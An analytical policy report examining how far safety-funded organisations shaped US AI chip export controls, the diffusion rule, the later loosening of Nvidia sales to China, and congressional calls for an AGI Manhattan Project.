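AI processors often have to wait for data because memory can't supply it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory chips close to the processor. CSIS puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times that of traditional memory. Three companies made nearly all HBM in 2023: SK Hynix had 53% of the market, Samsung 38% and Micron 9%.

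In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E, an improved version of second-generation high-bandwidth memory, and of everything newer. Chinese companies could not yet make HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, which Biden's officials had declined to do in 2022, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. It added 140 companies to the Entity List.

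Neither CSIS nor The Wire China names a safety group, or any other outside group, as the source of the HBM ban. The Wire China describes Commerce responding to hawks who pressed for more controls as Chinese companies kept making progress. It credits the NSC directorate that Chhabra led with a key role in Biden's export controls generally, so former CSET staff probably supported the ban. But the idea could have come from anyone who wanted to hold Huawei back and knew what its processors lacked, whether or not they feared an AI catastrophe.

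American equipment makers had long complained that such rules helped their foreign rivals. The Dutch and Japanese governments had tightened their controls less than Washington wanted, and the December rule left them room to continue doing so. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 did not propose removing existing controls and called for new ones on the components of chipmaking equipment.

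### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip restrictions well beyond China and sorted countries into three tiers. *Nvidia has done just fine* (Combs, 2025) lists 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, that could go on buying chips without the new restrictions. Countries in the middle tier, such as India, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import. The third tier, including China, Russia and Iran, would find it hardest to buy them.

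Officials had feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that by the end of 2024 both parties regarded diversion to China as the biggest risk. He also said that having more American chips abroad may let more of them reach China, but that limiting sales leaves a gap that Chinese companies could fill.

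Of the chip rules, this rule is the closest to compute governance, because it would have given Washington a say over large AI projects in most of the world. But the documented reasons for it are about American advantage. Buchanan defended it in April 2025 by arguing that computing power is fundamental to AI and that America and its allies have an extraordinary lead in it, so they should be careful where they send it. The only documented link between the rule and a safety-funded institution is Buchanan's former job at CSET.

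Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that it would help China spread its own AI technology, as China had with 5G. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, industry groups and leaders in Congress worried the White House was rushing to finish before Biden left. Officials had declared the rule was not a significant regulatory action, and so avoided the normal review. In May 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the rule "must go", and five days later Commerce announced that it had rescinded the rule.

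### Horizon's fellows

Critics of Open Philanthropy's influence have focused most on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022. Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and Homeland Security. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and Good Ventures gave Horizon a further $11.8 million in 2023. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

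Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. He saw the fellowships as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy advisers through a separate foundation.

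Levine answered that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursues no policy goals and does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. Both pointed out that other organisations also fund fellows. But an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, quoted in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it said applicants did not need any particular worldview. Levine may be right about how individual fellows were chosen, but language like that can affect who applies.

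The congressional offices played down their fellows' role. Heinrich's office said he decides his own policy, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. In any case, none of the four measures went through Congress, so the placements that attracted the most criticism are weak evidence that safety-motivated groups influenced the measures.

Two fellows worked closer to the chip rules. According to the Washington Examiner, one did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman was pressing BIS to be tougher. The other, a data scientist at BIS, researched whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Few hawks would have chosen that topic, so it shows that a safety concern reached the bureau that writes the rules. But the article does not connect either fellow with a particular rule, and a research project by one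 temporary employee is weak evidence of influence on the chip thresholds.

### Staff lent to government

Other organisations besides Horizon have used the 1970 law to place people in government. Cruz objected to the practice in letters to four agencies, including one to Raimondo that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published that July. He argued that the executive order had created a great deal of work, but that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs by April. He suspected that staff on loan had done the rest of the work, and pointed out that agencies do not have to report such loans to the government's personnel office. He feared that the staff served "their organizations' funders and not the American people", and named Moskovitz.

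The complaint about secrecy is fair, since outsiders cannot count the loans. But Cruz inferred the staff's role from a gap in hiring, and he asked for lists of names because he did not have them. He also conflated the funders. The Senate Commerce Committee titled its announcement *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, and in his letter to Matheny, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Safety donors were not the only ones to use the practice. As Cruz noted, Schmidt had used the same law to help place his own associates in the White House science office.

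The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reports that Matheny used the law to bring Buchanan into the White House on loan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work there, unlike that of the fellows whose pay came from Horizon. Buchanan told the paper he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same power to hire AI experts.

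The article also links Buchanan's work on chips to Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. But Buchanan had called for restraints on China's computing power in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The article also wrongly says that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The administration rescinded the diffusion rule but left the October 2022 controls on China in place.

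### Which measure depended on them most?

Of the four measures, the executive order's reporting rules have the strongest evidence of influence by safety-motivated groups. RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order, and three of the order's provisions were fairly close to what a RAND official had publicly recommended.

Even so, the order as a whole would probably have existed without RAND. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, co-written by Venkatasubramanian, one of the safety movement's sharpest critics, so it had other reasons to act on AI. Most of the order's 100 or so actions were not about catastrophe. Safety advocates more likely made a difference to section 4, where they seem to have affected the form of the rules, including the use of computing power to decide who must report. But others were also pushing for rules on advanced AI. Sam Altman,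 the head of OpenAI, was urging Congress to license it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing framework. As a rough judgement, without safety-funded groups there was perhaps an even chance that the largest developers would have had some duty to report by the end of 2023, and a lower chance of a duty triggered at 10²⁶ operations.

The evidence on the chip rules is thinner partly because fewer people have looked for it. Politico and Cruz both investigated RAND's part in the executive order, but BIS drafts export controls in private, and nobody has published a comparable account of who wrote the December 2024 rule. If safety-funded research influenced one of the later chip rules, Matheny's remark makes the October 2023 update the most likely one. Most of the public evidence that safety groups influenced chip policy towards China after 2022 consists of that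 remark and the fact that former CSET staff worked in government.

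## What happened to the controls once these officials had left government?

Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan left government with Biden in January 2025. Their departure allows a rough test of how much the chip controls depended on former CSET staff, because the controls should have lasted without them if hawks in both parties wanted the policy for their own reasons. Over the next two years the Trump administration let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China, while members of both parties in Congress tried to stop the sales.

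### The H20 and the H200

The first major change to the China controls after Biden's team left made them tighter. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which halted sales. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip's processing power was low enough to stay under the threshold, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

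The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. Software Plaza's *Nvidia Pushes Back Against GAIN AI Act, Warning of Global Competition Risks* called this an "unusual deal", since governments do not normally take a share of sales they had restricted on security grounds.

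Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. This time the government's share was 25%, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Since October 2022, officials had presumed that they should refuse licences for chips as powerful as the H200. A BIS rule in January 2026 had them consider each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead, provided the applicant met extra security requirements.

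Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that, by 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, although the Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to China's military. BIS approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

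Few of these chips seem to have reached China. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. One reason was that Beijing had not allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the spring. Nvidia later made what it called limited shipments, and stopped them in November. But Washington's willingness to permit sales matters more than Beijing's limits on purchases for judging how far the policy depended on the officials who wrote it.

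Commerce also changed how it consulted. Biden's officials had drafted the 2022 controls in relative secrecy. In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The lawyer then joined a call with US agencies to explain Alibaba and ByteDance's position. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, which reported on the summary, found no clear evidence that Commerce had adopted any of the Chinese companies' edits.

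### The push in Congress

Hawks in Congress had already tried to limit the sales the administration could allow. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Congress left it out of the final text that December, not long after Nvidia's boss, Jensen Huang, met Trump to argue against it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

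In 2026 supporters tried again with three bills:

| Bill | Leading senators | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Require location tracking on advanced chips, and make exporters report diversion or tampering |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales |
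| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

The MATCH Act would extend US controls to the foreign-made chipmaking machines that Biden's officials left to negotiation in 2022. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. The AI OVERWATCH Act is a response to the H200 decision, and a revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

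The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 to approve a version of the Chip Security Act. By September, Senate Republicans had agreed to put the bills in a large package of amendments to the defence bill, according to Roll Call. Industry groups lobbied hard against them. One group, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote that the tracking bill would reinforce the idea that American products are untrustworthy. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compared the bills to a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and says it led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts.

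### The allegations about Nvidia

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and US investigators already suspected it of smuggling chips. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he never believed the executive was a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

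At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) also reported that the criticism came from both parties.

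The administration had already tightened one part of its policy. Chinese AI developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 would reach the limit.

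The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule, which the administration had already stopped enforcing. It brought back some of that rule's limits on third countries but dropped its control on exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Safety advocates worried about dangerous models spreading would probably have wanted to keep that control.

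BIS issued the new rule 18 days after the newspaper's report. That is very little time to write such detailed rules, so officials had probably already started, and the scandal may have sped up their work. The scandal had a clearer effect on politicians. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. The bills were well advanced before the allegations, so the scandal cannot explain why they existed.

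By 3 December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the three measures. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed defence bills by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), and lawmakers were still negotiating the final text. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%.

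The administration had still not endorsed the bills, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed. The defence bill could also stall over other matters, the hardest of which were total spending and the conflict with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, which gives Republicans a reason to settle the bill's terms before then.

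### Who lobbied for the bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official, lobbied for chip restrictions in both years. In September 2025, Carson and Oren Cass, head of the conservative think tank American Compass, urged Congress to keep the GAIN AI Act. *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (Carson and Cass, 2025) called advanced chips "the jet engines of the modern economy" and focused on American firms, universities and start-ups waiting for supplies. Economic nationalists such as Cass could support this argument without any concern about AI catastrophe.

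Carson signed a later letter with McGuire, from Biden's team, and two officials who had worked for Trump: Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith, who had served on the National Security Council. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National security leaders urge Congress to pass GAIN AI Act* called all four national security leaders.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) continued its campaign in 2026. In April it asked the White House to ban exports of chips that could help China copy American AI models, according to the Russian outlet RTVI's *Эксперты призвали США запретить экспорт ИИ-чипов в Китай*. In *ARI applauds committee passage of key bills targeting AI chip exports*, it also supported the administration's request for another $215 million for BIS and a programme to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. Legis1, a website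 that covers Congress, puts spending by ARI's lobbying operation at $2.81 million but does not give the period. It places the group between the technology industry and advocates who warn of existential risk, so ARI only partly fits the definition of an AI safety advocate.

Other groups fit the description better but did less on chips, as far as the public record shows. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is linked to a nonprofit that has warned of human extinction from AI, took part in the debate over the GAIN AI Act. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That sum is large compared with ARI's, but the campaign was about AI safeguards in general. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger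 limits on AI, included export controls and visa restrictions in its platform in October, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic is the most powerful supporter with a stated concern about catastrophe, but it also has commercial interests. It backed the GAIN AI Act along with Amazon and Microsoft. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) noted that the bill would have exempted trusted companies from some licences, which could have given these firms an advantage. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, some people suspect that Anthropic is willing to annoy Nvidia because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips. Other AI companies that wanted Nvidia's chips had reason to keep quiet, because Nvidia, in the words of Chris MacKenzie of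 ARI, "can move you to the back of the line."

Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and about $3.5 million that year by mid-November. These sums are not vastly larger than ARI's, but Huang could make his case to the president in person, and no safety group had comparable access. Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the gift preceded the H200 approval by months, although the timing alone does not show that the gift influenced the approval.

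Safety advocates, China hawks, Amazon and Microsoft all supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but Nvidia opposed it with the White House's backing, and it failed. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the administration's position predicted the outcome of lobbying in Washington far better than money did.

### The sponsors' own records

Nvidia has suggested that its opponents are "doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* traces the label to effective altruism. It also quotes Banks defending his measure as an "America First amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Banks has long wanted tighter limits on technology sales to China, as PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) noted.

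Cotton's record is the most useful evidence that hawks did not need safety advocates to think of having Congress stop a president from trading away controls. In July 2019, while Trump was offering to ease restrictions on Huawei during trade talks, Cotton and a group of senators from both parties introduced a bill to stop the government from taking the company off the Entity List without an act of Congress. That was five months before Khan's first CSET brief on chips. AI OVERWATCH rests on much the same idea as the 2019 bill.

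The Democratic sponsors had their own reasons. Schumer had proposed a 27.5% tariff on Chinese goods in 2005 over China's currency policy. Warren, who has spent much of her career attacking large companies, complained at the December hearing that Huang had boosted Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and that the government had let him.

The sponsors would probably have wanted bills of this kind without the safety movement, but the movement may have affected the bills' form. In 2024, a year before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, researchers at IAPS, a think tank with money from safety donors, were studying how to check the location of AI chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House version, is a physicist and could have found the idea without them. A draft or an email showing that the sponsors relied on the research would be much stronger evidence of influence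 than the similarity between the research and the bill.

### What the change of government can show

The loosening is some evidence that the chip ban depended on particular people. Little more than three years after the 2022 team won its argument with the Treasury and Commerce, the government was licensing hundreds of thousands of chips that the team's rule would have blocked. The ban was also the part that had seemed to depend most on CSET's alumni. Equipment controls, which the administration's AI plan proposed to extend, survived the change of government much better.

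Nvidia is a simpler explanation for that difference. It was by far the richest company with a stake in the rules, and it wanted to sell chips, not chipmaking equipment. The chip ban might therefore have been loosened first no matter who had written it.

The loosening was also Trump's decision, and he had made similar ones before. In 2018 he eased penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as a favour to Xi Jinping during trade talks, even though Pottinger and other hawks were working for him. In 2025 he was negotiating with Xi again, and they discussed chip sales. Chhabra might have lost the argument even if he had still been in the White House, so the loosening may show that the controls depended more on the president than on his staff.

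In April 2025 Trump also dismissed several hawkish National Security Council officials of his own, including Feith, who held the post that Chhabra had held under Biden. The government still imposed the H20 restriction days later, but fewer officials were left to defend it when the administration reconsidered it in July. If their absence helped Nvidia, that is evidence that expert staff matter, but Feith was a China hawk with no known tie to the safety movement.

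The push in Congress, on the other hand, shows that many politicians with no such tie wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips, but not that they would have banned the sales in 2022. By 2026, ChatGPT and its successors had made the importance of AI chips obvious to people who had ignored them. The ban was also existing policy by then, so members of Congress who had never proposed one could defend it against a president who was giving it up. Some of the demand for AI OVERWATCH therefore resulted from the 2022 controls, and isn't independent evidence that they were coming anyway.

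The officials who wrote the controls kept working on them after leaving office. McGuire signed letters to Congress, Buchanan defended the policy in public, and Chhabra went to Anthropic, which supported the bills. The period after January 2025 shows what happened when they still had their contacts and arguments but no longer had government jobs.

The comparison can settle little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that the chip ban depended on CSET's alumni. She puts the chance of a loosening after they leave at 80% if the ban depended on them and 50% if it did not, because trade talks and Nvidia could have caused one anyway. She puts the chance of a bipartisan push to restore the ban at 70% if it depended on them and 90% if it did not. The loosening raises her probability that the ban depended on them to about 62%. The push in Congress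 then lowers it to about 55%, if the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent.

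## Did safety writers bring about the calls for an AGI Manhattan Project?

Chip controls are meant to slow China down, but some people in Washington have also wanted the government to fund a programme to build AGI before China does. The best-known call for one came in November 2024, from a body Congress created to monitor China. Five months earlier, a former OpenAI safety researcher had published an essay urging something similar.

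### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the national-security effects of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Congressional leaders of both parties choose its members. The commission published its annual report on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The first was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China.

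The commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between government agencies and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give goods the project needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first. Private companies would therefore have built AGI with public money and priority access to scarce equipment. The commission did not ask for a secret government laboratory, and its recommendation did not address how to keep AGI under control.

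Its definition of AGI was muddled. It described systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which fits the usual meaning of AGI. These systems would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

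The recommendation appears at the front of a long chapter on technology, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It has no endnote, and the commission discussed AGI only where it recommended racing to build it. The chapter's evidence on AI covers chips, cloud computing, data, chatbots and weapons. None of it shows that China was trying to build AGI, and much of it suggests that the United States was comfortably ahead. Chinese engineers and industry insiders said their companies were at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba said two years. Chinese companies struggled to get enough advanced chips, and censorship rules threatened to hold back their models. But some analysts thought that by June 2024 the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures. Beijing was also spending heavily on computing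 power, and China had said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made that claim himself, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power. He has no known background in AI safety. At the time he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the military. He had worked on policy at Google and written a book about technological conflict with China, and he later joined Trump's State Department. The transcript *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024) shows that he also co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on which the technology chapter drew, and gave its opening statement.

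Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, explained the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025). Schriver, the vice-chairman, had been a Pentagon official for Asia in Trump's first term, and Kuiken had been a national-security aide to Chuck Schumer. Neither is known as a safety advocate. The public record does not show who drafted the recommendation.

Safety-funded institutions did contribute to the chapter. An analyst from CSET testified at the February hearing about Chinese investment in AI, and the commission cited the centre's studies of Chinese military purchasing and Huawei's chips. It also cited *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article that Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, wrote with two colleagues. The endnotes cite a 2024 paper on compute governance to help define computing power. The commission used all this work for facts about China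 and technology, and some of those facts weaken the case for a race.

### What "Situational Awareness" argued

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 50,000 words, in June 2024. The first essay claims that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the series "relies on lots of speculation and projection".

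He reached that date by extending trends. OpenAI's GPT-2 model of 2019 wrote about as well as a young child, he argued, and GPT-4, four years later, was more like a clever high-school student. He credited more computing power, algorithms that used it more efficiently, and changes that let a model use abilities it already had, for example by working through a problem in steps. The first two were each growing about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together. He expected the two together to grow between 1,000-fold and a million-fold in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 100,000-fold. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he thought it could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job.

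After that, Aschenbrenner expected progress to speed up sharply. Companies could run millions of copies of such a system to do AI research, and the copies might make ten years of progress in one. The resulting superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that American companies had to build their largest data centres in the United States or in allied countries.

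Aschenbrenner called the last step "The Project". He predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 because it would not let a start-up control such an important weapon. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He also argued for this outcome, writing that government control was an unattractive idea but the only way to keep the technology out of hostile or reckless hands.

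Aschenbrenner's argument was also about safety. He thought nobody yet knew how to control a system much smarter than its makers, and that finding out would take time. With a lead of only two months, he argued, the United States would have to rush. A lead of a year or two would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment, and perhaps offer China a share of the benefits in return for not racing.

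Aschenbrenner's career clearly places him in the safety movement. He started at Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class in 2021, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He wrote an academic paper on economic growth and human extinction, and worked at the philanthropic fund that Sam Bankman-Fried financed. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he disputes its account.

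Aschenbrenner's stated motives are more mixed. He called his position "AGI realism" and distinguished it from that of the "doomers", whose calls for a pause he thought unrealistic. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in persuading people that it was near. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 blog post by Dubach, describes him as a libertarian, a hawk and an alignment researcher. His hawkish ideas are the ones that resemble the commission's.

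### Did the essay reach the commission?

The essay could have influenced the commission's report, which was finished more than five months after the essay came out. By then the essay was well known in politics. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended it on social media in September 2024, although she held no office. When the commission's report appeared, at least one effective altruist publicly blamed the movement for contributing to it, because so many important people had read the essay. No published list of the essay's readers in Washington supports that impression, and no commissioner has publicly said that they used the essay.

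The commission's section on AI shows little sign of borrowing from Aschenbrenner's essay. In it, the commission did not name him, and it used "situational awareness" in the ordinary military sense of a commander's grasp of a battle. It gave no date for AGI and did not mention an intelligence explosion or locking down the companies' secrets. These were the essay's most distinctive claims, and each would have strengthened the case for a crash programme.

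Both texts pair AGI with the Manhattan Project and a race against China, and both expect private companies to do much of the work. The commission's DX rating also rests on the Defense Production Act, the law that Aschenbrenner's readers associate with The Project. But DX ratings are a standard Pentagon tool for urgent weapons programmes, so anyone with experience of defence purchasing could have suggested one. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most Americans would think of for a secret race to build a decisive weapon.

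A commissioner might have read the essay and taken only its broad conclusion, which would leave no trace in the text. The choice of AGI as the goal could quite plausibly have come about this way. An advisory body that cared only about Chinese military power could have asked for a programme on drones or code-breaking, which the rest of the chapter would have supported better.

Yet by late 2024 a commissioner could have learned about AGI from many people. OpenAI had named AGI as its purpose since 2018, and ChatGPT had made the company famous. In May 2024, about three weeks before the essay appeared, Schumer and Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. They asked Congress's committees to define AGI better and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was. Horizon's fellows had worked for three of the four senators. Safety advocates may therefore have helped to put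 AGI on Congress's agenda, but mainly as a risk to study, whereas the commission treated it as a goal to pursue.

### Who was already talking about a race?

The idea of an AI race with China is much older than the essay. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. Chinese commentators called the defeat of China's best Go player by Google's AlphaGo in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. By 2021 the NSCAI, under Schmidt, was telling Congress that America had to win the competition.

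These statements were about military strength, industry and prestige, not AGI, and people made them when most officials thought of AI as a set of useful tools. They explain why a body devoted to China would present AI as a race, and why it would probably have done so even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has earlier sources, and the first prominent one came from someone worried about safety. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* in Politico's magazine. He wanted the government to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety measures. The companies would train risky models in secure government data centres cut off from the internet, and jointly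 research how to control them. One of Hammond's aims was to stop the companies racing each other.

A reader who remembered only the title could easily have turned this into a call to build AGI first. Hammond's project would also have given the government much of what it would need for a race, including its own data centres and the companies' best researchers.

Hawks were making the same comparison. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive and Helberg's boss, wrote in The New York Times in July 2023 that AI weapons had brought about "our Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and he rejected calls to pause AI research. In a 2025 book, he and a colleague called for a new Manhattan Project for battlefield AI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that allies of Trump had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan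 Projects" for military technology. The report came six weeks after the essay, so the drafters could have read it, but they were writing about weapons and said little about AGI.

Helberg had therefore heard this kind of language at work a year before the essay came out. His views more likely came from his job at Palantir than from Aschenbrenner, though the essay may have made it more respectable to talk about AGI in those terms.

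OpenAI, Palantir and their suppliers also stood to gain from a programme that paid AI, cloud and data-centre companies under long contracts. OpenAI was asking Washington that autumn to help it build data centres, and in the week before the commission's report its chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" with China. Commercial interest is at least as plausible a cause as a safety essay, though the timing does not prove that any of these companies lobbied the commission.

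### Safety authors against the race

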